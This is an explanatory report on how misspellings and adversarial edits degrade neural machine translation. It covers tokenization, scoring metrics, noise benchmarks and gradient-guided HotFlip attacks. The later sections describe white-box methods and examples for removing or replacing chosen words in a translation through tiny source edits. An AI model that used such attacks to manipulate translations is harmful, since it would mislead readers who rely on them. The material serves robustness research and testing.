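# Noisy and worst-case inputs that break machine translation, and the benchmarks built from them

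## How neural translation reads text, and how its errors are scored

Machine translation automatically converts text in one language (the source) into text in another (the target). Since the mid-2010s, most systems have been neural networks that learn from millions of sentence pairs, mostly from edited writing such as news, parliamentary proceedings and official documents. But much of the text people want to translate, such as chat messages, reviews and comments, contains typing errors, slang, missing accents and words stretched for effect. Noise is the usual name for any such departure from edited, standard text. From 2017 on, researchers showed that small amounts of noise could ruin the output of systems that did well on clean news.

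In 2017 Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) traces the mistake to confusion between two Arabic words that differ by one character.

This report covers noise in the text that people give a finished translation system. Noise in the training data is a separate problem. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) added German sentences paired with untranslated copies to a German–English training set. The score fell from 27.2 to as low as 3.2 on a 100-point scale because the network learned to copy its input.

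### Encoder, decoder and attention

A neural translation system assigns each possible target sentence a probability given the source, and outputs one with a high probability. Its encoder turns the source into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Its decoder then produces the target one word at a time, from left to right, and each new word depends on the source vectors and the words already produced.

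The first encoders squeezed a whole sentence into a single vector, and long sentences came out badly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and let the decoder draw on them selectively. For target word i, the network computes a score e_ij for how well each source position j matches, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the source vectors h_j:

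α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Attention lets the decoder weigh several source words when it chooses each word of the translation. To translate "the man" into French, it must choose among *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*, and the choice depends on the noun. The system built by Bahdanau and colleagues correctly produced *l'homme* because it gave weight to "man" as well as "the".

A small error can spread through this design in two ways. Each source vector also carries information about the surrounding words, so a corrupted word alters the vectors of its neighbours. The decoder also builds on its own earlier output, so a wrong word near the start becomes part of the context for everything after it. Errors can spread in the same two ways in the transformer, which displaced recurrent networks after 2017, and in large language models. Many language models have no separate encoder.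 Instead, as Peters and Martins (2024) explain in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, the source becomes part of the text that the decoder continues.

### Words, subwords and characters

Before a network can translate text, a program has to cut it into units from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own vector. Bahdanau and colleagues used words as the units, keeping the 30,000 most frequent in each language and replacing all others with one placeholder for "unknown". Unknown words lowered translation quality. The best model scored 28.45 on the full test set and 36.15 on sentences without unknown words, though such sentences may be easier in other ways too. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) gives *nosie* for *noise* as an example of a letter swap. A word-based system would replace *nosie* with the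 same placeholder it uses for a rare surname.

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, split rare words into pieces using byte pair encoding, a method borrowed from data compression. The program starts with every word as a string of letters, counts all neighbouring pairs of units in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. From the toy list *low, lowest, newer, wider*, it merges l + o, then lo + w, and also e + r at the end of a word. It can then write *lower*, which was not on the list, as low + er. Frequent words end up as single units. Rare words stay in pieces, which suits most of them because the pieces mean something. Of 100 rare German words that Sennrich and colleagues examined, 56 were compounds and 21 were names.

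A misspelled word is also rare, but its pieces mean nothing. Suppose the program has learned four merges in this order: n + o, i + s, is + e, no + ise. These merges turn *noise* into a single unit. In *nosie* the first merge still works, but i no longer comes before s, so the second and later merges fail. The network receives four units, no + s + i + e, instead of one. A reader may not notice the swap, but nothing in the new sequence shows the network that *nosie* resembles *noise*.

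Real vocabularies are larger but behave the same way. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) records that *development* is one unit while *develpoment* becomes de + vel + p + oment. Sometimes the pieces are misleading, as when *youneg*, a typo for *young*, is split into you + neg in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025). In *Noisy Text Data* (2020), *natuee* splits into nat + ue + e, whose vectors do not combine into anything close to the vector for *nature*. The network has also had little training on such fragments. Byte pair encoding always splits a given word the same way, so, as *BPE-Dropout* (2019) shows, common letter strings appear in the training text mostly inside longer units.

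The third option is to feed the network single characters. *Nosie* is then the same five letters as *noise* with two of them swapped, which looks like a much smaller change. But the sequences are several times longer, which makes the network slower, and the gain may not be large. The character-based systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested contain filters that respond to short runs of letters, and a swap disrupts those runs. The three-letter runs in *noise* (noi, ois, ise) are all different from those in *nosie* (nos, osi, sie).

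### BLEU, chrF and COMET

Human ratings are the most trustworthy way to measure the harm, but they are slow and expensive. Most results therefore rely on automatic metrics, which score the output by comparing it with a reference, a translation that a person wrote.

BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts shared word sequences. Let p_n be the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, where no sequence counts more often than the reference contains it. Then

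BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) if the output has c words and the reference a larger number r. Suppose the reference is "the noise kept the children awake all night", and consider three outputs:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the nose kept the children awake all night | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 70.7 |
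| the racket kept the children awake all night | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 70.7 |
| the children could not sleep all night because of the noise | 6/11 | 3/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

The first and second translations get the same score, although only the second is right. The third is also a good translation, but it scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, which makes zeros rare, but the score still favors the reference's wording.

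ChrF applies the same idea to characters. It takes runs of up to six characters and combines precision P (the share of the output's runs that the reference contains) with recall R (the share of the reference's runs that the output contains):

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The usual β of 2 gives recall more weight than precision. ChrF gives partial credit for the right word with the wrong ending. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that chrF agreed better than BLEU with human judges on whether an altered sentence kept the meaning of the original. But chrF compares letters rather than meaning, so it ranks the "nose" sentence above the "racket" sentence. It can also reward a system for leaving a source word untranslated if the word resembles its translation.

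COMET scores translations with a trained model rather than a count. In the basic design described in *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), a multilingual language model turns the source, the output and the reference into one vector each (s, h and r). A small network then takes the combined vector [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|], where ⊙ is multiplication element by element, and predicts the rating a human would give. The model is trained on ratings people gave to earlier machine translations. On pairs of English–German translations where people preferred one to the other, Rei and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.248 for BLEU, 0.321 for chrF and 0.427 for their best model. These correspond to agreeing with the human preference about 62, 66 and 71 per cent of the time, so COMET is clearly better but still a poor guide to any single sentence.

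COMET scores run from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply them by 100, but even useless output scores well above 0. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, replaced every English–German translation with an empty line and still got 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a real system. Fluent sentences about something else got 0.373. A fall from 84 to 60 on the 100-point scale is therefore about half the distance to the score for empty output. Output in the wrong language can score almost as well as a correct translation. Russian in place of Ukrainian got 0.807, while proper Ukrainian got 0.832. Zouhar and colleagues advise a second check with BLEU or chrF, which is especially useful for noisy input because irrelevant or untranslated output is the kind of error to look for there. They also got 0.796 and 0.837 for the same translations from two versions of the software,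 so COMET scores from different papers are hard to compare.

Noisy sources also cause a problem for COMET, which takes the source as an input. Its language model works on subwords, so a typo can break up a word just as it does in the translation system. Peters and Martins avoid this by giving COMET the clean source. This is possible when a program added the errors, but a real Reddit comment has no clean version unless somebody writes one.

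Errors in the source text may not affect these scores much, for the slightly worrying reason that the scores depend far more on the reference. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) scored good translations against an unrelated source, then against an unrelated reference. For German to English, the average score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the unrelated source and to 0.428 with the unrelated reference. Across all their language pairs, the reference mattered more than ten times as much as the source. This probably helps to explain why Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, could use automatic speech transcripts in place of the source, despite the errors in them. Transcripts with fewer than 20 per cent of words wrong worked better than a machine translation of the reference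 back into the source language.

All three metrics depend heavily on the reference translation, and informal text can have more than one reasonable reference. French *ouiii*, for example, could become "yes" or "yesss". *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) found that datasets treat such cases differently, so a system can lose points for a defensible choice. COMET seems least dependable on this kind of writing. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a language model acting as judge disagreed with a COMET-type metric in 21 to 50 per cent of cases on conversation and social media, compared with roughly 10 per cent on formal text.

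As a rule of thumb, Nishimwe and colleagues disregard score differences below 0.5 COMET points (on the 100-point scale) or 2 BLEU points. Differences at these thresholds match human opinion on which system is better about 75 to 80 per cent of the time.

### Random, natural and worst-case errors

Researchers can score a system on input with random errors, errors that people really make, or the worst error within some limit, and the scores can differ widely.

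Random errors are the easiest to test. A program swaps or deletes as many letters in clean text as the researcher chooses, and the reference translation stays valid. But the resulting score is an average over errors that people may never have typed. Users care about natural errors, which researchers have to collect from lists of real misspellings or from real posts that someone must then translate. Real posts also mix typos with slang and unfamiliar topics, which makes it harder to tell what caused a bad translation.

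To find a worst-case input, researchers first set which changes are allowed, such as substituting one letter anywhere in the sentence, and then look for the allowed change that most harms a given system's translation. A sentence of ten six-letter words in a 26-letter alphabet has 1,500 possible single substitutions and more than 1.1 million possible pairs of substitutions. Researchers therefore search for a harmful change instead of translating every variant, often using the model's gradients, which estimate how much each change would increase its error. The damage found this way is a lower bound on the worst case, because the search may have missed a more harmful change.

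An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a system fail. Not every changed translation is a failure. If an edit turns German *Nacht* (night) into *nackt* (naked), "naked" is the correct translation, so Ebrahimi and colleagues ruled out edits that produce another known word. Michel and colleagues state the condition more generally, saying that the alteration should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the target. To measure this, they add two scores, each from 0 to 1: the similarity between the altered and original source, and the relative loss in translation quality. A sum above 1 means the attack damaged the translation more than the source.

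Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either alter sentences without feedback or submit altered sentences and observe the translations. Commercial services keep their parameters private, so outsiders can test them directly only as black boxes. If such a test finds little damage, the system may be robust, or the attacker may not have searched well enough.

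## Scrambled letters and human misspellings (2017–2018)

By 2016 some researchers expected character-based translation to cope with misspellings. *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation* (Lee, Cho and Hofmann, 2016) presented char2char, a system that reads and writes single characters, and described it as robust against a few spelling mistakes. The only evidence was one sentence, *Warum solltne wir nich Freunde sei?*, with errors in *sollten* and *nicht*. char2char translated it as "Why should we not be friends?", while a system that read subwords produced "Why are we to be friends?". Two studies in 2017 tested the idea on whole test sets, and it mostly failed.

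### Typing errors made by a program

Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) open *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* with an example from Google Translate. In February 2017, it translated an English sentence about paying for a restaurant meal perfectly into German. When they swapped a few neighbouring letters, it left *mneu* (for *menu*) untranslated and translated *no*, a misspelling of *on*, as *nicht* ("not").

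They went on to train two German–English systems on data from WMT, an annual translation competition. One read subwords, and the other built a vector for each word from its characters. A program then damaged a test set of news sentences in three ways. It swapped neighbouring letters with a probability of 5 per cent at each position, replaced 5 per cent of characters with random ones, or scrambled every word while keeping its first and last letters in place. For words of six letters, a rate of 5 per cent means roughly one error in every three or four words. Heigold and colleagues also gave both systems further training on sentence pairs of which half were clean and half had damaged sources. The BLEU scores were:

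| Test text | Subwords | Subwords, noise-trained | Characters | Characters, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| 5% swaps | 19.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| 5% replacements | 16.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| All words scrambled | 3.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 20.0 |

Lee and colleagues were partly right, since swaps lowered the character system's score by about 6 points and the subword system's by about 12, but neither system could translate scrambled text. The inner letters of a ten-letter word have up to 40,320 possible orders, and almost none of them appear in training text. Training on noisy text helped the character system more and barely lowered its score on clean text.

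Heigold and colleagues urged caution about these results because a program had generated all the errors using a few simple rules. They called for tests on text that users actually type.

### Three systems and five kinds of error

Belinkov and Bisk first posted their study in November 2017 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2018. They translated TED talk transcripts from French, German and Czech into English, with between 800 and 1,400 test sentences per language.

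Belinkov and Bisk compared three systems. For char2char, they used the models that Lee and colleagues had already trained. Its filters respond to runs of one to eight characters, and it then condenses every five positions into one vector, ignoring word boundaries. Nematus is a toolkit from the University of Edinburgh whose models read subwords made by byte pair encoding. The third, charCNN, keeps the word as its unit but computes the word's vector from its spelling. It slides 1,000 filters, each six characters wide, along the letters and keeps the strongest response of each. They trained charCNN themselves for all three languages and ran the other two systems on German and Czech only.

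Four of the five kinds of error were synthetic:

- *Swap* exchanges two neighbouring letters in every word of at least four letters, but leaves the first and last letters alone (*noise* becomes *nosie*).
- *Middle Random* shuffles everything between the first and last letters, again only in words of at least four letters (*nisoe*).
- *Fully Random* shuffles all the letters of every word (*iones*).
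- *Keyboard Typo* replaces one letter in every word with a neighbour on the keyboard (*noide*).

Natural errors were harder to obtain because Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled text with translations, so they built lists of words and the ways people had misspelled them. The French list came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, mostly to accents, verb endings and words that sound alike. It covered 65,156 words, with an average of 2.7 errors each. For German, they combined Wikipedia revisions with texts by language learners, which gave only 1,344 words. The 6,036 Czech words came from essays by non-native speakers.

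A program then replaced every word in the TED talks that was on the list with one of its misspellings, chosen at random. The German list was short but contained many common words, so this changed 40 per cent of the words in the German test set. The figures for French and Czech were 41 and 51 per cent.

People had made these misspellings, but in other sentences, and their number and position were artificial. Some produced another correct word, as when *sieht* ("sees") became *zieht* ("pulls"). Ebrahimi and colleagues excluded such cases from their attacks, but here a system that translates *zieht* as "pulls" loses points.

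### How far the scores fell

All three systems did badly with every kind of error (BLEU, rounded to one decimal place):

| Source | System | Clean | Swap | Middle Random | Fully Random | Keyboard Typo | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | charCNN | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| German | charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| German | char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
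| German | Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| Czech | charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Czech | char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Czech | Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

Keyboard typos did more damage than Middle Random in six of the seven rows, although Belinkov and Bisk had expected them to be much easier than random scrambling because they leave most of the word intact. One likely reason is that keyboard typos also change the short words that Swap and Middle Random leave unchanged.

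Small training sets cannot explain these results, because only charCNN had one, with between 122,000 and 235,000 sentence pairs per language. Lee and colleagues trained char2char on 4.5 million German and 12.1 million Czech pairs. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) lists 4.2 million German and 52 million Czech pairs for the Nematus models, plus millions more made by machine-translating English news back into the source language. Human judges at WMT ranked the Edinburgh systems first for both German–English and Czech–English. More data does not help much if hardly any of it contains the errors in question. On German, charCNN held up best against natural errors despite its small training set, though it had the advantage of training on TED talks like those in the test.

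A better objection is that the tests contained too many errors. Few people misspell two words in five, and researchers had no counts of errors in real posts with translations until MTNT, the benchmark of Reddit comments. But Belinkov and Bisk also tested lower rates, and these results are more informative than the main table. With about 15 per cent of German words changed, Nematus scored 22.6 with natural errors, 21.6 with swaps and 21.8 with full scrambling. At an equal rate, the kind of error made little difference to the subword system. Natural errors look much milder in the table mainly because they changed only 38 per cent of the words in the German test set, compared with 51 per cent for swaps and 77 per cent for full scrambling.

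The lower rates also give a sense of how far the damage spread. Suppose each misspelled word spoils exactly one word of the translation, and the errors fall independently of each other. If a share d of the words contains an error, a sequence of n words escapes damage with probability (1 − d)^n. Each p_n in the BLEU formula shrinks by that factor, and the average of the exponents 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so

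BLEU(d) = BLEU(0) × (1 − d)^2.5

For Nematus on German with natural errors, this comes very close to the real scores:

| Words changed | Actual BLEU | BLEU if each error spoils one word |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| 3.7% | 31.3 | 31.1 |
| 7.6% | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| 15.2% | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| 22.6% | 17.6 | 18.0 |
| 37.8% | 10.7 | 10.4 |

The match is probably partly luck, because some misspelled words will have been translated correctly while others caused errors in neighbouring words. Still, a fall in BLEU from 34 to 11 is roughly what one would expect if six words in ten were translated as well as before. BLEU drops sharply when errors are spread evenly through a text, because they break up nearly all the longer word sequences.

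The extreme density of errors explains the most dramatic scores, but sparse errors also harm translation. One misspelling in every 27 words lowered Nematus's score by about 3 points, more than the 2-point difference that Nishimwe and colleagues treat as meaningful. These scores are averages over errors in arbitrary places, whereas white-box attacks, which followed in 2018, look for the places where an error does the most damage.

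The same figures qualify the case for character-level models. Nematus scored higher than char2char on clean German and kept its lead until about one word in five contained a natural error, after which char2char did better.

### The "Cambridge" text and human readers

Middle Random imitates a text that circulated online in September 2003. The text, written in scrambled words, reported a Cambridge University finding that the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. Belinkov and Bisk gave a German version to a native speaker who had never seen it. The speaker translated it without trouble, but the three systems failed in different ways.

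Nematus copied most of the German, including *Stduie* (for *Studie*, "study") and *Rlloe* (for *Rolle*, "role"), with an occasional English word such as "splashed". Char2char repeated the phrase "one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtätten". CharCNN's output correctly identified Cambridge University but then added invented text, including "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". Google Translate's output in February 2018 mixed copied and invented text and began with "After being stubbornly defiant". Readers can tell from copied words that something has gone wrong, but they may not notice an invented phrase, especially if the rest of the text is fluent.

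Humans read this scrambled text far better than machines translate it, but the text is unusually easy. Matt Davis, a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, explained that its many short words do not change, most letters move only a little, and the reader can guess what comes next. Other sentences scrambled by the same rule are much harder, and few people will recognise *magltheuansr* as *manslaughter* at first sight. Davis knew of no Cambridge research behind the text, and traced the idea to a 1976 thesis from Nottingham.

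Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled letetrs*, measured how fast 30 students read English sentences in which about 40 per cent of the words had transposed letters. Reading speed fell from 255 to 227 words a minute when inner letters had moved, and to 163 when the beginning letters had moved. The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, though half said they had not understood a few words. With swaps in 41 per cent of the German words, Nematus lost about four-fifths of its BLEU score. Reading speed and BLEU measure different things, but swapped inner letters clearly disrupt machines more than people.

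It is less clear that people can read the other synthetic errors. Rayner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which replacing inner letters with dissimilar ones tripled reading time. Belinkov and Bisk conclude that people can decipher random letter orders without special training, but they did not test readers on text made of fully scrambled words like *iones*. A system that fails on such text may be doing no worse than a person would.

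### Correcting the source first

Belinkov and Bisk also tried correcting the natural errors with Google's spell-checker. They accepted its first suggestion for every word it flagged, then ran the result through Google Translate. The errors had lowered the French score from 43.3 to 16.7, and spell-checking raised it to 21.4. The German score had fallen from 38.7 to 18.6, and spell-checking raised it to 25.0. The Czech score had fallen from 26.5 to 12.3, and spell-checking lowered it further, to 11.2.

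Czech words have many endings, so the spell checker often offered a long list of forms, and the first was frequently wrong. But even in German it recovered only about a third of the loss. It probably missed many of the French errors, because a wrong verb ending or a word that sounds like the right one is often itself spelled correctly. A corrector that used the whole sentence might have done better. This test covers only what a user could have done in 2018 by accepting the first suggestion each time.

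### Ignoring the order of letters

Belinkov and Bisk then tried to make the system itself more robust. Their simplest idea, a model called meanChar, represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors:

w = (e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(c_n)) / n

Here e(c) is the vector for the letter c. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so *noise*, *nosie* and *iones* all get the same vector, and scrambling cannot affect the translation. But genuine anagrams also get the same vector. German *ein* ("a") and *nie* ("never") have the same letters, so the network can distinguish them only by the surrounding words.

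On French, meanChar scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled text, while charCNN scored 42.54 on clean text and 1.71 on fully scrambled text. The German results were similar, with 27.53 for meanChar and 34.79 for charCNN on clean text. On Czech, meanChar failed almost completely, scoring 3.73, possibly because Czech expresses so much grammar through word endings. MeanChar also offered no protection against errors that change the letters themselves. Natural errors lowered its scores to 12.58 on French and 9.41 on German, both lower than charCNN's.

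Training meanChar on noisy text gave erratic results, and some are hard to believe. A French model trained on a mixture of keyboard and natural errors scored 31.30 on scrambled text. When Belinkov and Bisk added fully scrambled sentences to the mixture, the score dropped to 3.10. But because meanChar averages letters, it represents a scrambled sentence the same way as a clean one, so they had in effect added clean text. That should not ruin a model, and it seems more likely that some of these training runs failed. The scores are therefore weaker evidence against averaging letters than they appear, at least for French and German.

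### Training on errors

Their other remedy was adversarial training. They replaced the source side of charCNN's training data with a damaged copy and left the translations as they were. For mixtures, the program picked one kind of error at random for each sentence. These are the main results for German:

| Errors in training | Clean | Swap | Fully Random | Keyboard Typo | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
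| None | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Fully Random | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard Typo | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Fully Random + Keyboard Typo | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Fully Random + Keyboard Typo + Natural | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

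Each model did well on the kinds of errors it had trained on, but mostly not on others. Training on full scrambling also made models robust to swaps, which are a mild form of scrambling, but the reverse was not true. Training on keyboard typos left the score for natural errors unchanged at about 14, and training on both scrambling and keyboard typos raised it by less than 2 points. The results for French and Czech followed the same pattern.

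Training on a mixture of all three kinds of noise worked against all three, but it lowered scores on clean text by 3.5 points for the German model and 5.6 for the French model. After this training, charCNN also managed to translate the first half of the Cambridge text, up to "it doesn't matter which technology in a word is going to get".

CharCNN's filters respond to letters in a particular order, so Belinkov and Bisk examined the filters' weights to see how it could learn to read scrambled words. After training on full scrambling, each filter gave nearly the same weight to all six positions, which amounts to taking an average. The network had therefore learned to do something like meanChar. The weights varied much more across positions after training on keyboard typos or natural errors, and by an intermediate amount after mixed training. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that different filters learn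 to handle different kinds of error, though they did not test this directly.

The score of 34.59 for natural errors probably overstates how well the model handles misspellings in general, because the errors in the training and test text came from the same list. The German list held about 3,400 misspellings, and the training text had some four million words, so the model could have learned most of the misspellings individually, as if they were extra vocabulary. Belinkov and Bisk checked that the share of unseen words in the test set had not fallen, but they did not hold back part of the list to test the model on misspellings it had not seen.

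The list also explains why this model lost 9 points on clean German text and almost 14 on clean French text. The program replaced a listed word wherever it occurred, so the training text lacked the correct spellings of many common words. Heigold and colleagues had left half of their sentences clean, and their character system lost only 0.1 points.

### What people get wrong

To see why synthetic errors were poor preparation for natural ones, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. They attributed 34 per cent to the sound of the word, such as *Tud* for *Tut*, where the final *d* sounds like a *t* in German, and *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*. Another 32 per cent had missing letters, such as *sebst* for *selbst*. The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and inserted letters.

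All four synthetic errors preserve the length of a word. Swapping and scrambling only reorder its letters, and a keyboard typo replaces one letter with another. A model trained on such text therefore gets no practice with dropped letters, as in *sebst* for *selbst*. Keyboard typos also replace letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, not with letters that sound alike.

With only 40 examples, these percentages could easily be off by 15 points. They also describe the people on the list, many of whom were learning German. Someone who spells a foreign language by ear makes different mistakes from a native speaker typing fast on a phone, and swapped letters may well be more common in chat messages than they were here. Still, the explanation fits the results and implies that training on more suitable synthetic errors should carry over better to natural ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves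 Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) partly confirmed this. It used a different mixture, which included inserted letters, and recovered between 20 per cent (Czech) and 50 per cent (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors.

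## Searching for the edits that do most damage (2018–2020)

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself next to a bulldozer, with a one-word Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Even an error this serious hardly changes an average score over a test set, because only one word is wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues begin their 2018 study with this case. They wanted to know how badly a system could fail on a slightly altered input.

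News reports support most of the story. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, cites a police spokeswoman who confirmed that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and soon released him. The Guardian's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest* (2017) adds that police questioned him for several hours, that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, and that Facebook apologised.

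The cause of the error is less certain. Ebrahimi and colleagues say the system confused two words that differ by one character, and Magid also mentions a difference of one letter. But commenters on the linguistics blog Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) could not agree on which word the system had confused with the caption. One candidate means "slaughter them", which does not quite match the output. Another, with one letter missing, is closer to "hurt". A third reader pointed out that some dictionaries list a rare sense of the verb in the caption, "to attack in the morning". If the system used that sense, it had not confused any letters. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, blames dialect. Facebook said only that its system had misinterpreted the post. In all of these accounts the man made no typing error, so the case is poor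 evidence about misspellings, though it does show how much harm one mistranslated word can do.

### Estimating the effect of an edit

Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted a method from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which was built to fool a program that sorts news stories by topic. In one story about a South African township, changing *mood* to *mooP* switched the program's label from world news to science and technology, with 95 per cent confidence.

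For translation, they attacked a system with the same design as Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN, also trained on TED talks. The system's loss J(x, y) is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct translation y given the source x, so a higher loss means a lower probability for the correct translation. The attacker looks for the edit that raises J the most.

The network reads each character as a vector with one entry per letter of the alphabet, 1 for the letter that is there and 0 for all the others. Replacing letter a with letter b at position j of word i therefore means adding a vector v that has −1 in the entry for a, +1 in the entry for b, and 0 everywhere else. For a small change, the slope of J at the starting point gives an estimate of the result:

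J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J(x) · v = ∂J/∂x_ij^(b) − ∂J/∂x_ij^(a)

The estimated damage is the difference between two partial derivatives. One backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, gives these derivatives for every letter at every position.

Take a toy system that reads only the German word *tag* ("day"), in an alphabet of four letters. It gives the correct translation a probability of 73 per cent, so J = −ln 0.73 = 0.31. Suppose the backward pass returns these derivatives:

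| Position (current letter) | a | e | g | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (t) | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 2 (a) | −0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 3 (g) | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Replacing the *a* with *g* has an estimated effect of 0.27 − (−0.27) = 0.54. None of the other eight possible flips scores higher, so the attacker picks *tgg*.

These derivatives come from a system in which the probability of the correct translation is 1/(1 + e^s), where s is the sum of one weight for each letter. The flip raises s from −1 to 1, which raises the loss by 1.00 to 1.31. This increase is almost twice the estimate because the slope gets steeper as s rises. The estimate still gives the right flip in this toy system, but it may not in a deep network, where letters interact.

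The method also handles other edits by treating them as several flips at once. A swap is two flips. Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, so turning *noise* into *nxoise* means changing *o* to *x*, *i* to *o*, *s* to *i*, *e* to *s*, and the blank after the word to *e*. A deletion shifts the letters to the left.

### Combining several edits

One backward pass ranks single edits. To combine edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues used three strategies, which trade speed against thoroughness.

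The one-shot attack edits every word at once, choosing the change that looks most damaging for each. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it ignores how the edits affect each other. Greedy search makes the single best edit in the sentence, recomputes the gradients for the altered sentence, and repeats, but it never undoes an edit. Suppose edits A, B and C alone raise the loss by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, B and C together raise it by 1.2, and any pair that includes A raises it by only 0.9. Greedy search starts with A, so it never finds the best pair.

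Beam search keeps several partly edited sentences at each step instead of one. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept five, and ranked candidates by the true loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit. A beam of that size would find B and C in the example above. But the search still examines only a tiny share of the possible combinations, and chooses them using the same estimate.

They checked this estimate on the German test set by making the flip it ranked highest in every word and comparing the predicted increase in loss with the real one. The Spearman correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree, was 0.61. That roughly corresponds to putting two random sentences in the right order seven times out of ten. This figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because both quantities are sums over the words of a sentence, so longer sentences will tend to have higher values of both.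 The check also compares whole sentences with each other, whereas an attacker has to rank the possible edits to one sentence. The search clearly finds harmful edits, but it is unknown how much worse the true worst case would be.

### Breaking, removing and replacing

An untargeted attack is meant to make the translation as bad as possible, in any way. Ebrahimi and colleagues argued that some errors matter far more than others. Mistranslating "good morning" as "attack them" led to an arrest, whereas "fish bicycle" would only have puzzled the reader. The team therefore added two attacks with narrower goals.

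A controlled attack removes a chosen word from the translation, for instance "not" or "joked". The attacker maximises J(x, y_t), the loss on that word t alone, and ignores the rest of the sentence. A targeted attack replaces the word with a particular other word t′, by minimising J(x, y_t′). These are published examples of each kind, the first from Michel and colleagues and the other two from Ebrahimi and colleagues:

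| Attack | Change to the source | Change to the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | *Ils*, *directement*, *engageant* → *Ilss*, *dierctement*, *engagaent* | "They direct it directly by engaging more cases." → "de plus." |
| Controlled | *Auguste* → *Afuiguste* | "a woman named Augustine" → "a woman named Rutgers" |
| Targeted | *Psychotherapeut* → *Psy6hothearpeiut* | "a therapist's therapist" → "a psychopath" |

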